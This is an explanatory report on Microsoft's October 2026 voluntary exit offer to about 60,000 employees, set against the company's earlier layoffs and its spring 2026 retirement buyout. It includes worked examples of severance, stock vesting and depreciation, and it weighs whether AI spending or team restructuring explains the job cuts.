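# Microsoft's October 2026 Voluntary Exit Offer to 60,000 Employees

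## The offer in brief and the terms needed to follow it

On 26 October 2026 Microsoft told about 60,000 of its employees that they could resign in exchange for severance pay. Amy Coleman, the company's chief people officer, announced the program, called the Voluntary Exit Offer (VEO), in a memo that Microsoft also published on its blog. The offer is open to employees in the United States, Canada, India and the United Kingdom whose teams are taking part and whose jobs rank no higher than level 70, a senior executive grade on Microsoft's internal scale. Those who accept will leave on 31 December 2026. Microsoft had about 223,000 full-time employees at the end of June, according to ABC News' *Microsoft offers quarter of global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026), so the offer reached roughly 27% of them. Reports in October put the decision deadline in early December, and *Microsoft staff have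 until 9 December to decide on exit offer* (Ingham, 2026) later gave 9 December as the deadline for staff in the UK.

The 60,000 figure is the number of employees who may accept the offer, not a forecast of how many will leave. John (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* that a Microsoft spokesperson expected fewer than 5% of them to accept and said the company would never want all 60,000 to leave. Five percent of 60,000 is 3,000 people, a little over 1% of Microsoft's workforce. The share of eligible employees who accept a buyout is called its take-up. By early December, Microsoft had not published a take-up figure for the VEO.

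Press accounts differ on Microsoft's aim. OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026) describes the offer as an effort to reduce headcount further, while the spokesperson told John that Microsoft did not intend a significant reduction. Both descriptions can be true, because losing 3,000 people without replacing them would reduce headcount but leave the company about the same size.

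### Buyouts, layoffs and what a departing employee receives

A buyout is a payment that an employer offers to employees who agree to resign. In a layoff, the employer dismisses employees because it has eliminated their jobs. Suppose an employer wants to reduce a team from ten people to eight. In a layoff, the employer chooses which two leave, whereas in a buyout it makes the offer to all ten and each decides whether to accept. More or fewer than two may accept, and they may be the people the employer most wanted to keep.

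Employers have reasons to put up with that uncertainty. In April 2026, when Microsoft was preparing an earlier buyout for long-serving US staff, Fortune (2026) quoted Moran, an employment lawyer, who said that a layoff can require an employer to evaluate each person's skills and performance to limit the risk of lawsuits. A buyout, she said, lets the employer encourage people to leave without finding fault with their work. She also assumed that an employer offering a buyout wants to cut staff. "Voluntary" means that the employee decides whether to leave, and an employer can run a voluntary program because it wants a smaller payroll. Other evidence is needed to determine whether Microsoft wanted that in October.

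Severance is the pay and benefits that an employer gives to a departing employee, usually scaled to length of service. If an employer paid two weeks' salary for each year worked, someone earning $156,000 a year, or $3,000 a week, would leave with $12,000 after two years and $60,000 after ten. Many employers also set a minimum so that recent hires do not leave with almost nothing. *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Microsoft's minimum in the United States is eight weeks' pay. For the person in this example, that would be $24,000.

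Besides salary, Microsoft's usual package includes health care for a time, help finding new work, and company stock. Stock matters a good deal at a technology company, where shares may make up a large part of a senior employee's pay. Employees receive these shares through vesting, the scheduled transfer of promised shares into their ownership. For example, if an employer promises a new engineer 400 shares that vest in equal parts over four years, she owns 100 after one year and 200 after two. If she resigns then, she keeps the 200 and ordinarily loses the rest.

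A severance package with continued vesting reduces that loss. If the engineer's shares vest every three months, 25 at a time, and her package continues vesting for six months after she leaves, she receives another 50 shares and gives up 150. OPB calls the stock component "stock options", which strictly are rights to buy shares at a set price, but both Herrera and Stan (2026), in *Microsoft buyouts*, report it as continued stock vesting. Microsoft's stock reached a record high in October 2026, as ABC News noted, so an employee weighing the offer that month had more to lose from unvested shares than a few months earlier.

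### The fiscal year

Microsoft's fiscal year, the twelve-month period it uses for accounting, runs from 1 July to 30 June and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2027 therefore began on 1 July 2026. The retirement buyout of spring 2026 fell in fiscal 2026, and the VEO of October 2026 fell in fiscal 2027.

The quarters shift in the same way, so the first quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on 30 September (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*). Microsoft was due to report its results for that quarter two days after announcing the offer. Those results cover July to September, so they cannot show what the VEO cost or saved. The employees' decisions and departures fall in the second quarter, which ends on 31 December, the day they leave. Any salary savings would begin in the third quarter, in January 2027.

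### How equipment and salaries reach the accounts

Much of the argument over the offer concerns Microsoft's spending on machines and on people. Cash leaves the company in much the same way for both, but accountants record the two differently.

Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. The company spreads an asset's price over its expected life, subtracting part of it from profit each year, and this yearly charge is called depreciation. A salary pays for work already done, so the company ordinarily subtracts all of it from profit in the year it is paid.

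In this hypothetical example, a server system costs $6 million and should last six years, and an employee earns $200,000 a year. For simplicity, the company pays for the system at the start, the system is worth nothing at the end, and the salary never changes.

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server system: cash paid | $6,000,000 | $0 | $6,000,000 |
| Server system: charge against profit | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $6,000,000 |
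| Salary: cash paid | $200,000 | $200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Salary: charge against profit | $200,000 | $200,000 | $1,200,000 |

In the first year, the system uses as much cash as 30 such salaries but lowers profit by only as much as five. Anyone who compares a company's capital expenditure with its payroll therefore has to say whether they are comparing cash or profit. To offset the system's cost, a company short of cash would have to do without 30 employees for one year, while one that only wanted to hold its reported profit steady would have to do without five for all six years.

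Depreciation also builds up. If the company buys one identical system at the start of every year, the charge is $1 million in the first year, $2 million in the second, and $6 million by the sixth. If it instead stops buying after the third year, its cash spending on servers drops to zero at once, but the charge stays at $3 million a year through the sixth year and disappears only after the eighth. Heavy spending therefore lowers a company's profits for years afterwards, unless revenue grows to cover the charge.

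A company that wants lower costs next year can employ fewer people, but it can do little about depreciation on servers it already owns, short of selling them or writing off their value. Severance only delays the saving from job cuts. Eight weeks' pay for the $200,000 employee is about $31,000, and after that the company no longer pays the salary. This flexibility is one reason a company in the middle of a building program might cut its payroll even when its staff are doing useful work.

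Microsoft's headline figure for capital expenditure includes finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases but that the company pays for over time. Data centers also have running costs, especially electricity, which reduce profit as they arise, just as salaries do.

### What Microsoft sells and why it builds data centers

Microsoft sells the Windows operating system, office software such as Word and Excel, Xbox games and consoles, and an AI assistant called Copilot. It also runs Azure, a cloud service that rents computing power and storage to other organisations over the internet. Azure depends on data centers, large buildings filled with servers and the equipment that powers and cools them.

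TechRepublic's *Microsoft Offers First-Ever Retirement Buyouts to Thousands of Employees* attributes Microsoft's growing spending on computing to its customers' demand for generative AI models, which produce text, images or computer code on request. Developers need computing power to train such a model, which means adjusting it on very large amounts of data, and every later request from a user takes more server time. With traditional software such as Windows, an extra copy cost Microsoft very little. Each additional customer for an AI service, however, needs a share of a physical machine, so Microsoft cannot sell much more AI without building or renting more capacity.

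That capacity is expensive and has been getting more so. ABC News reports that investment in AI data centers, likely to pass $700 billion in 2026, has pushed up the prices of memory chips, processors and electricity. Microsoft is among the largest spenders, with capital expenditure projected at $145.3 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Herrera.

### Three explanations for the offer

Coleman did not mention AI in her October memo, as Millward points out, but people may still conclude that AI caused the departures because Microsoft is spending so much on it while paying employees to leave. "Caused" can mean several things, and three explanations are in circulation. More than one may be true, since one team may have less work because of AI while another is only being asked to save money, but we would expect to find different evidence for each.

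One explanation is that AI now does work that employees used to do, so Microsoft needs fewer people. Moran gave AI, along with financial pressure, as a reason buyouts are becoming more popular among employers. A Microsoft spokesperson told OPB that AI was not driving the company's buyouts, and Coleman said the jobs Microsoft cut in July 2026 "are not being replaced by AI", though she accepted that AI was changing how people work. A company's account of its own motives cannot settle the question, especially when its remaining staff will hear it. Better evidence would be specific teams that kept up their output with fewer people because AI had taken over identifiable tasks.

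Another explanation is that Microsoft is moving money from payroll to equipment. As it buys servers, depreciation rises, and it spends less on salaries to protect its profit margin, the share of revenue left after costs. This does not require AI to be able to do anyone's job, because the departed employees' work may pass to colleagues or simply stop. According to Millward, the investment bank KeyBanc similarly described the VEO as an effort to preserve margins while infrastructure costs rise. For this explanation to hold, the salaries saved have to be large enough to matter beside the cost of the equipment.

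The last explanation is that Microsoft is reshaping its teams, losing people in some places and adding them in others, without much change in total headcount. The company's own statements suggest this. KIRO 7's *Microsoft offers ‘voluntary exit offer’ for thousands of employees* (2026) quotes Coleman as writing that the offer gives participating organizations "another way to adapt their workforce to changing needs". In July, she reported in Microsoft's *The latest in our company transformation* that the company had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the previous year, a practice known as redeployment. If reshaping is the main cause, Microsoft should be hiring and redeploying people while it pays others to leave, and its total headcount should fall by much less than the number who leave. But "changing needs" could describe almost any job cut, including one made because AI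 had taken over the work or because the company wanted the money for servers.

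## 2014 to 2025: Microsoft's mass layoffs and its hiring

Microsoft linked job cuts to changing business needs years before it sold generative AI. On 17 July 2014 Satya Nadella, who had become chief executive that February, told employees that the company would cut up to 18,000 jobs, about 14% of its workforce, over the next year. Microsoft had dismissed about 5,800 people in its previous large layoff, in 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft will cut 18,000 jobs by June 2015*.

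### The phone business, 2014 and 2015

About 12,500 of the 18,000 jobs were in the factories and offices of the mobile phone business that Microsoft had bought from the Finnish company Nokia three months earlier. The purchase had added about 25,000 people, twice the number of phone jobs cut, and raised Microsoft's workforce to about 127,000.

In *Starting to Evolve Our Organization and Culture* (2014), Nadella gave two reasons for the cuts. First, Microsoft had promised savings from combining Nokia's phone business with its own, and it wanted some Nokia designs to run Windows. Second, he wanted a simpler organization across the company, with "fewer layers of management" and more people reporting to each manager. He wrote that Microsoft was also adding jobs in other areas. "I guarantee you Microsoft is going to keep hiring like crazy," Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist in Seattle, told Bloomberg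 in an interview excerpted in the University of Washington's *Bloomberg interviews Ed Lazowska, Matt McIlwain, others, on Microsoft job cuts* (2014).

Microsoft eliminated about 19,000 positions in the year to June 2015, slightly more than it had announced, according to the accounts published with its *Shareholder Letter* of October 2015. About 13,000 of them were in the phone business. The other 6,000 were in the rest of the company, which had employed about 102,000 people before the purchase, so that part lost roughly one job in 17. The Seattle Times' *Microsoft layoffs signal a changing culture* (2014) put the cuts around Puget Sound, the area that includes Microsoft's headquarters, at 1,351. Microsoft recorded a one-off restructuring charge of $1.3 billion for the whole plan. The charge covered severance, the consolidation of its buildings and reductions in the value of some assets.

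Microsoft announced a second round of layoffs within a year, in July 2015. It planned to cut up to 7,800 more jobs, mostly in phones, or almost 7% of its 118,000 employees. Fortune (2015) reported an expected restructuring charge of $750 million to $850 million, and Microsoft recorded $780 million. The company also took a $7.5 billion impairment charge, which is a reduction in the recorded value of assets whose cost a company no longer expects to recover. That charge was about as large as the price of the Nokia business, which The Christian Science Monitor had reported as $7.2 billion.

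Microsoft gave an unusually specific explanation for the phone cuts. It said that in the first half of 2015 the phone business had missed its targets for handsets sold and revenue, and had earned less than planned on what it did sell. Phone revenue then fell from $7.7 billion in fiscal 2015 to $3.4 billion in fiscal 2016, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2016), its annual report to the US securities regulator. In fiscal 2016 the company also recorded another $630 million of impairment on phones and $480 million of restructuring charges. The revenue figures support Microsoft's explanation for the phone cuts, but no comparable figures can test its claim that it cut 6,000 other jobs to simplify how it worked.

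### Pandemic hiring and the cuts of 2023 and 2024

During the pandemic, people working and studying from home needed more of Microsoft's software and cloud services, and the company hired quickly to meet the demand. Fortune (2023) reports that Microsoft's workforce grew by 36% in two years, from 163,000 in June 2020 to 221,000 in June 2022.

On 18 January 2023 Microsoft announced that it would cut 10,000 jobs by the end of March, a little under 5% of its workforce. Nadella (2023), in *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity*, wrote that customers had increased their digital spending during the pandemic and now wanted to "do more with less". He also wrote that organizations everywhere had become cautious because recession had begun in some economies and was expected in others. DW (2023) reports that Microsoft attributed the layoffs to "macroeconomic conditions and changing customer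 priorities" in a regulatory filing.

Joshua White, a finance professor at Vanderbilt University, was blunter, telling Fortune the cause was "overexuberance in hiring". Both explanations can be true, since a company that has hired for a boom has too many people when demand slows. Microsoft was cutting about one job for every six it had added since June 2020.

Sources told The Verge, a technology news site, that the layoffs affected marketing staff and people working on the HoloLens headset and the Edge web browser, as well as the game companies 343 Industries and Bethesda. The Verge Today, which carries that report, also mentions a cut of about 1% of the workforce in 2022. Microsoft took a $1.2 billion charge, which Windows Central's *Microsoft confirms that it's cutting 10,000 jobs* says covered severance, changes to its hardware products and the consolidation of leased offices. The charge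 comes to $120,000 for each of the 10,000 jobs, so average severance must have been lower.

Nadella's 2023 memo also described AI as the start of "the next major wave of computing", and he promised to keep hiring in strategic areas. AI was already influencing where Microsoft wanted to put its people and money. But it is very unlikely that AI had taken over the work of the 10,000 people being laid off, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only seven weeks earlier.

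As with Nokia, the next large layoffs came soon after an acquisition that had added staff. In January 2024 Microsoft cut about 1,900 jobs in its gaming division, less than 1% of its workforce, after completing its purchase of the game publisher Activision Blizzard, according to Malinga (2026) in *Microsoft gives eligible employees an exit option*. Overlap between the two companies is a plausible reason, although the timing does not prove it.

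### Who lost their jobs in 2025

Microsoft announced more than 15,000 job cuts in 2025, between 6% and 7% of its workforce. Most came in two rounds, about 6,000 in May and about 9,000 in July. Axios (2025) reports that the May round was the second of the year and, at that point, the largest since 2023.

The company's main stated aim was to have fewer managers. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told investors in April that Microsoft was "reducing layers with fewer managers" (Fortune, 2025). When the May layoffs began, the company said they would affect every level, team and region but focus on managers, according to Newsday.

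Microsoft's layoff notices to Washington State make it possible to check that claim, because they list the job titles affected and show which employees were managers. US law generally requires a large employer to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. GeekWire reports that the May notice covered 1,985 people, about a third of the round, including 475 who worked remotely.

Halverson's *Hit hardest in Microsoft layoffs?* counted 817 software engineers in the notice, 41% of the total. Another 373 were product managers, who work on a product's development and launch but do not build it. About 349 more had "program management" in their titles, which usually means coordinating projects. Most employees with these titles do not supervise anyone, and the notice classified only about 16% of the program management group as managers. Ford and Day's *Microsoft layoffs hit coders hardest with AI costs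 on the rise* (2025) found relatively few customer-facing jobs, such as sales or marketing, in the same data.

Across all occupations, just under 17% of the people in the notice were managers. Ford and Day point out that this was about the same as managers' share of Microsoft's whole workforce at the end of 2023. Cutting managers and other staff in equal proportion does not flatten a company's structure. If a division of 1,000 people, including 170 managers, lays off 100 people, including 17 managers, it keeps 153 managers among 900 people, which is still 17%. If 35 of the 100 had been managers, the share would have dropped to 15%, and each remaining manager would have had more people to supervise.

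This is good evidence that the May layoffs in Washington did little by themselves to thin out management. But the notice leaves out two-thirds of the round, and a company can also remove a layer of management by giving some managers other work. Halverson cites internal memos in which senior staff told employees that managers would have more people reporting to them.

Engineers' 41% share of the layoffs in Washington is not enough to show that Microsoft singled them out. Nadella had said in April that AI was writing up to 30% of the code in some projects, and Ford and Day discussed the layoffs alongside the spread of AI coding tools, but the notice lists job titles without giving reasons. It also covers the area around Microsoft's headquarters, where engineers probably make up more of the staff than elsewhere. Even across the whole company, 35% of employees worked in product research and development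 in June 2026, according to Microsoft's annual report for that year.

An executive in the Windows business told staff that his organization would have more developers for each product manager, following an industry trend, and that those who remained would take on more work. Some developers expected to inherit tasks from the product managers who had left. In these accounts, colleagues rather than AI take over the work, though AI tools might make the larger workload easier to manage.

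One engineer told Halverson how she learned she had lost her job after a year and a half at the company. She arrived at 9 a.m., received an invitation to an 11 a.m. meeting and joined a call with about 150 others. The organizers had muted the microphones and disabled the chat. She said leaders in her organization had no say in who was laid off. If so, someone higher up chose the names, which would fit a company-wide savings target better than a redesign by each team. This is one anonymous employee's account, though, and leaders in other parts of Microsoft had more influence over the layoffs. Scott Guthrie, who ran the cloud and AI group, told his staff he had spent months moving people into priority jobs to reduce layoffs.

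The July round affected a different mix of people, including sales staff. A spokesperson said it would affect less than 4% of the workforce, across teams, regions and lengths of service, and again gave fewer management layers as an aim, along with simpler processes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Cuts 9,000 Workers in Second Wave of Major Layoffs* (2025). The gaming division also lost jobs because Microsoft had decided to "end or decrease work in certain areas of the business", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft cuts 9,000 jobs in latest round of layoffs* (2025). When a company cancels a game, the people making it may lose their jobs without other people or software taking over their work.

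State records cover much less of this round. GeekWire reports that only 830 of the 9,000 jobs, or about 9%, were in Washington. The workers cut there included nearly a dozen game designers, three audio designers, two mechanical engineers and some staff of Microsoft Research, according to People Matters' *Microsoft cuts 830 jobs in first wave of planned 9,000-role layoffs*. Microsoft also cut 305 jobs in the state in June and 40 in August, which brought its Washington total to 3,160, Halverson reports in *Microsoft lays off dozens of WA workers*. That is about a fifth of the jobs Microsoft cut worldwide in 2025, so the state notices cannot show which occupations lost the most jobs over the year.

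### Nadella's memo of July 2025

Unlike in 2023, Microsoft made no company-wide announcement of the May layoffs. Nadella addressed all employees on 24 July, three weeks after the second large round began. In *Recommitting to our why, what, and how*, Nadella (2025) wrote, "By every objective measure, Microsoft is thriving." He said that the company was making larger capital investments than ever, that some people in the industry and at Microsoft were being rewarded "at levels never seen before", and that overall headcount was "relatively unchanged". He acknowledged that the layoffs seemed incongruous with this. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Satya Nadella on the ‘enigma of success’ in the age of AI*, also contrasted the thriving business with its more than 15,000 layoffs.

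Nadella called the situation "the enigma of success in an industry that has no franchise value". He appears to have meant that a technology company cannot rely on its established position to keep its customers. Microsoft had to maintain its existing business while building new ones, and employees would have to unlearn old ways of working. He said Microsoft would change from a "software factory" to an "intelligence engine", supplying AI that customers could use to make their own tools.

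The memo gives some support to each of the three explanations for Microsoft's job cuts, but Nadella did not choose among them. He mentioned record investment and layoffs in the same paragraph, but did not say the layoffs paid for the investment. He also wrote that the company needed "a new production function". In economics, a production function relates what a business uses, such as labor and machines, to what it produces. A new one could mean that AI does more of the work, or that Microsoft spends more on servers for each person it employs. His remarks about reorganized teams and expanding responsibilities fit the explanation that Microsoft is reshaping its workforce.

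His statement about headcount was accurate. Microsoft reported 228,000 employees in both June 2024 and June 2025. Hood had said in April that headcount in March was 2% higher than a year earlier, according to Value the Markets' *Microsoft to lay off about 3% of its workforce*. GeekWire attributed the stable total to continued hiring.

### How many people Microsoft must have hired

An announced layoff tells us how many jobs a company plans to eliminate. To find the net change in employment, we also have to count the people who join and those who leave for other reasons, such as a new job or retirement. The relationship is:

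People who joined = change in headcount + people laid off + people who left for other reasons

Microsoft reports its headcount every June and announces its large layoffs, but it doesn't report how many other employees leave. Adding the layoffs to the change in headcount therefore gives the minimum number of people who joined, because any other departures would mean that more had joined.

| June to June | Headcount at start | Headcount at end | Change | Large layoffs | Minimum who joined |
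|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2015 | 127,000 | 118,000 | −9,000 | 19,000 | 10,000 |
| 2019 to 2022 | 144,000 | 221,000 | +77,000 | 0 | 77,000 |
| 2022 to 2024 | 221,000 | 228,000 | +7,000 | 11,900 | 18,900 |
| 2024 to 2026 | 228,000 | 223,000 | −5,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |

The starting figure for 2014 is the press estimate made after the Nokia purchase. In the last row, Microsoft announced 15,000 layoffs but its headcount fell by only 5,000, so at least 10,000 people must have joined during those two years. Over the seven years from June 2019, at least about 106,000 people joined. Counting smaller rounds of layoffs, such as the 1% cut in 2022, would raise these minimums.

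Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, made the same point about the October 2026 offer. "They have been hiring while they have been laying people off," he told John. Phillips counted about 20,000 announced layoffs since 2024, which seems to include the 4,800 jobs Microsoft cut in July 2026.

The table may overstate how many people Microsoft recruited, for two reasons. It counts staff who arrived through acquisitions, so the row for 2022 to 2024 includes Activision Blizzard employees whom Microsoft did not recruit individually. It also assumes that everyone in an announced layoff left, but Microsoft redeployed about 4,000 employees in the year to July 2026. Even if all of them had been among the 15,000 whose jobs it cut, which is unlikely, roughly 6,000 people would still have had to join between June 2024 and June 2026.

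Microsoft almost certainly hired many more people than the minimum, because people resign and retire from every large company. If 5% of its employees did so each year, more than 11,000 would leave annually, and Microsoft would have needed over 30,000 recruits in those two years to finish with 223,000 employees. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Microsoft had hired about 75,000 workers since 2019, but that figure is close to the net growth in its workforce. A full count of hires would also include replacements for everyone who had left.

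A company can also shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who resign. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software code, stopped hiring in May 2025 and planned to start filling vacancies again in July. At a resignation rate of 5% a year, a six-month hiring freeze across all of Microsoft would have reduced its workforce by about 5,700 people, nearly as many as the May layoff.

Microsoft kept hiring, so it is hard to argue that its layoffs up to 2025 were mainly a way of running the company with far fewer people. But it could have employed fewer people in work that AI can do and more in other work while its total headcount stayed stable. Headcount also doesn't measure the wage bill, which could rise or fall depending on whom the company hires. The annual figures cover only full-time employees, so they exclude outside vendors' staff, and Nadella had warned in 2014 that his changes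 would affect those workers too.

Microsoft's headcount growth also slowed sharply after June 2022, a change that does not appear in any layoff announcement. The company added almost 26,000 employees a year between June 2019 and June 2022, then only 7,000 in the next two years combined, even with the Activision Blizzard purchase, and none in the year to June 2025. Headcount then fell by 5,000 in the year to June 2026. Microsoft had about as many employees in January 2023 as in June 2022, so growth had stopped before businesses had much chance to use generative AI. AI therefore cannot explain why the expansion ended, although it may help explain why Microsoft did not start expanding again as its business grew.

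## April to June 2026: the retirement program for long-serving US staff

On 23 April 2026, Microsoft offered thousands of long-serving US employees cash and benefits if they chose to leave, whereas in its layoffs up to 2025 the company had decided who would go. Amy Coleman announced the offer, called the Voluntary Retirement Program (VRP), in a memo to staff. It was the first such program in the company's 51-year history, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI* (2026). A person familiar with the planning said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) only that Microsoft had never done buyouts "of this scale", so it may have offered smaller ones before.

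### Who could accept

To qualify, an employee had to work in the United States at Microsoft's level 67 (senior director) or below. The employee's age and years of service also had to add up to at least 70. Microsoft excluded anyone on a sales incentive plan.

Suppose Ruth, a 48-year-old engineer at level 63, joined Microsoft at 25. Her age and 23 years of service add up to 71, so she qualifies. Her colleague Martin is 58 and joined at 49. His age and nine years of service add up to only 67, so he does not qualify, although he is much closer to the usual retirement age.

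The rule favors long service because each year at the company adds two to the total, one for age and one for service. Someone who joined at 22 reaches 70 after 24 years, at 46, while someone who joined at 40 does so at 55. Some of those eligible were in their late 40s, and a few complained, according to GeekWire, that qualifying for "retirement" at that age did not feel like a benefit.

Microsoft did not publish an exact number of eligible employees. The usual estimate of 8,750 comes from multiplying two approximate numbers, the 7% of US staff who would qualify according to Bloomberg's source and the 125,000 people Microsoft employed in the US in June 2025. If the 7% was rounded, the share could be between 6.5% and 7.5%, or about 8,100 to 9,400 people. Microsoft said its US workforce had shrunk to 121,000 by the end of June 2026, and 7% of that is about 8,500.

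### What the package was worth

Eligible employees learned the terms on 7 May. Halverson reports in *Microsoft unveils details of buyout push, offers cash and healthcare* that those at level 64 and below would receive one week of base pay for every six months they had worked at Microsoft, while directors, at levels 65 to 67, would receive two weeks. The minimum was eight weeks of pay and the maximum was 39 weeks, or about nine months.

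Ruth's 23 years of service contain 46 six-month periods, so the formula would give her 46 weeks' pay, but the cap reduces this to 39. If she earns $156,000 a year, or $3,000 a week, she would get $117,000 instead of $138,000. Employees at her level reach the cap after 19 and a half years. Directors reach it in just under ten, so a director with ten years' service would get as many weeks' pay as one with 30. The minimum hardly mattered, because an employee at Ruth's level with less than four years' service would have had to be at least 66 to qualify.

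Avier Advisors (2026), a financial advice firm with clients at Microsoft, read the package documents and found that the company would pay this money as a lump sum within 30 days of departure. Participants would also receive their annual bonus with their last paycheck.

Health coverage was probably the most unusual part of the VRP. Microsoft would pay the full cost for the first year, and participants could then pay to stay covered for up to four more. Many Americans get health insurance through their employer and become eligible for Medicare, the public program for older people, only at 65. A US law known as COBRA lets people who leave a job keep the employer's insurance for a limited time, usually at their own expense. According to Avier, Microsoft's layoff packages had used a similar cash formula to the VRP's, but the company had typically paid for no more than six months of coverage and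 offered no extension beyond COBRA.

The value of this coverage depended heavily on age. It could last until 1 July 2031, by which time an employee who left at 60 would be 65 and could move straight to Medicare. Ruth would be 53, still 12 years from Medicare eligibility. For her, the coverage would be more useful as protection while she looked for other work or started a business than as a way to stop working for good.

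Employees who took the package would also lose less of their unvested stock. Their shares would keep vesting for six months after they left, or for 12 months if they had been at Microsoft for at least 24 years. Ruth, who had been there for 23 years, would get six months.

Some older participants could keep much more. Under an existing Microsoft rule, people who leave at 55 or older with at least 15 years of service keep most of their unvested awards, which continue to vest on their original schedule. According to Avier, the rule covers awards made more than a year before departure, and the VRP extended it to employees within a year of qualifying. A 54-year-old with 16 years of service would therefore have gained a great deal from the stock terms. A 60-year-old with 20 years would have gained less, because they could have resigned normally and kept most of the same shares.

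In practice the VRP was a buyout with an age and service requirement, since participants did not have to stop working. GeekWire found no apparent restriction on taking another job after accepting. Halverson notes that in 2022 Microsoft dropped noncompete clauses, which stop departing staff from joining competitors, for most of its US employees. Ruth could have taken the $117,000 and started work for a competitor in July.

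Employees had until 8 June to accept, until 22 June to sign a separation agreement, and until 29 June to change their minds. Their last working day was 1 July, the first day of fiscal 2027, so most of the expense fell in fiscal 2026 and the salary savings in fiscal 2027. If Microsoft did not replace Ruth, the salary it saved would equal her severance by the beginning of April 2027, not counting her health coverage and stock.

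### The charge and the take-up

Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told investors on 29 April that the program would cost roughly $900 million in the quarter ending in June. She assigned about $350 million to cost of revenue, which is what a company spends to provide the products and services it sells, and about $550 million to operating expenses, which include research, marketing and administration (Microsoft, 2026). GeekWire compared the total to one day of Microsoft's revenue.

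The $900 million estimate depended on how many people Microsoft expected to accept, which it did not disclose. The average would have been about $103,000 each if all 8,750 had accepted, $206,000 if half had, and $343,000 if 30% had. Ruth's package of $117,000 in cash, a year of insurance and six months of stock could plausibly approach $206,000. An average of $343,000 would be harder to reach unless many participants were directors with large stock awards. Microsoft may therefore have budgeted for more people than eventually accepted. GeekWire's *Microsoft's surprise retirement offer* (2026), a radio interview released as a podcast, includes a rumor that the company expected about half to accept. However, we cannot infer the expected take-up with any confidence without knowing the participants' pay and stock.

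On 6 July Coleman told employees that "more than 30%" of those eligible had chosen to take part. The deadline for withdrawing had passed a week earlier, so this should be close to the final result. She did not say how many people that was. The table shows how many it could be, with 35% as a plausible upper limit, because Microsoft would probably have cited a higher round number if the share had been larger.

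| Number eligible | Participants at 30% | Participants at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 8,100 | 2,430 | 2,835 |
| 8,750 | 2,625 | 3,063 |
| 9,400 | 2,820 | 3,290 |

If 8,750 employees were eligible, as is usually estimated, at least 2,600 left. A total of 3,000 is possible but would mean that about 34% accepted. Millward mentions "thousands of departures", which is consistent with any figure in this range. The acceptance rate was far above the 5% maximum that the company's spokesperson later suggested for the October offer.

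The program cost less than Microsoft had expected. In its results published on 29 July, Microsoft (2026) listed "lower-than-expected expenses" for the VRP among the unusual items that affected its quarter. Fewer employees may have accepted than Microsoft forecast, or those who accepted may have had lower pay or less stock. On that day's call with investors (Microsoft, 2026), Hood combined the saving with a $3.2 billion gain on Microsoft's investment in the AI company Anthropic and with losses and severance at Xbox. Together these items added 27 cents to earnings per share, but we cannot work out the VRP's cost from that total.

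The departures also did not affect the fiscal 2026 headcount, because Microsoft counted its employees on 30 June, a day before the participants finished work. That year's fall in headcount came mainly from the layoffs of July 2025.

### What Microsoft said the program was for

Coleman presented the VRP as a benefit to employees. She wrote that many of those eligible had spent years, some of them decades, shaping Microsoft, and that the company hoped to let them "take that next step on their own terms, with generous company support". Fortune (2026) quotes another part of the memo, in which she described a business moving with more urgency than she had ever seen. To keep up that pace, she wrote, Microsoft had to trust its managers and simplify how it worked.

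Hood told investors on a call in April that headcount had fallen over the past year and would fall again in fiscal 2027, because Microsoft was changing how it operated "to increase our pace and agility". In an internal memo before the call, she described smaller teams with clearer responsibilities and more accountability for results, according to Business Today (2026), which cites Business Insider.

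Her forecast did not require another large layoff. If Microsoft left the VRP participants' jobs empty and otherwise hired as many people as it lost, its workforce would shrink by a little over 1% in fiscal 2027. She still expected operating expenses to grow by a mid to high single-digit percentage, as the company spent more on computing power, data and skilled staff for AI research and development. The forecast is consistent with Microsoft moving some money from payroll to AI, though she did not say that the VRP was paying for the AI spending.

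By July Coleman was giving another reason for the VRP, listing it with moving people into new roles among the ways Microsoft was trying to reduce the need for job cuts. *Microsoft's workforce reduction strategy* (Barth, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that the program was part of the reason the July 2026 layoffs were smaller than those a year earlier. That is plausible, since every voluntary departure can bring a company closer to a target for headcount or cost. But the voluntary departures cannot have replaced layoffs one for one, because the July cuts fell mostly on Xbox and the commercial business, which sells to other organizations, and the VRP had excluded employees on sales incentive plans.

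The VRP selected people by age and length of service across almost the whole US company. That rule was better suited to reducing the cost of experienced staff, who often earn more than newer colleagues in similar jobs, than to replacing workers with AI or reorganizing particular teams. For those purposes, a company would want to choose people by the tasks they did or the teams they belonged to. Domenique Camacho Moran, the employment lawyer who explained the appeal of buyouts to Fortune, thought Microsoft had concluded that its people were doing jobs it needed, "maybe at prices that are too high". Her account fits the eligibility rule better than the idea that AI had made these particular employees unnecessary, though she was speaking as an outsider and Microsoft declined to comment for *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026).

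### How employees and commentators received it

Tech companies rarely offer programs like this. Todd Bishop, a co-founder of GeekWire, said in the radio interview that he was shocked and that the program reminded him of General Motors or IBM in earlier decades. On the day Microsoft announced the VRP, Meta said it would cut about 8,000 jobs, 10% of its workforce. Some Microsoft employees and human resources professionals praised the VRP on LinkedIn as more humane than a layoff.

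Others took it as a sign that Microsoft no longer valued experience. Tech Brew (2026) wrote that the company was ushering out its "old guard" while spending record amounts on AI infrastructure and struggling to make its AI products stand out. Gruber (2026), who blogs about Apple and the technology industry, mocked the threshold of 70 as low, saying he had read about an Apple employee whose age and years of service would soon total about 114. He also quoted Tom Warren of The Verge, who thought the program looked like a way to avoid a bigger round of layoffs before the new fiscal year.

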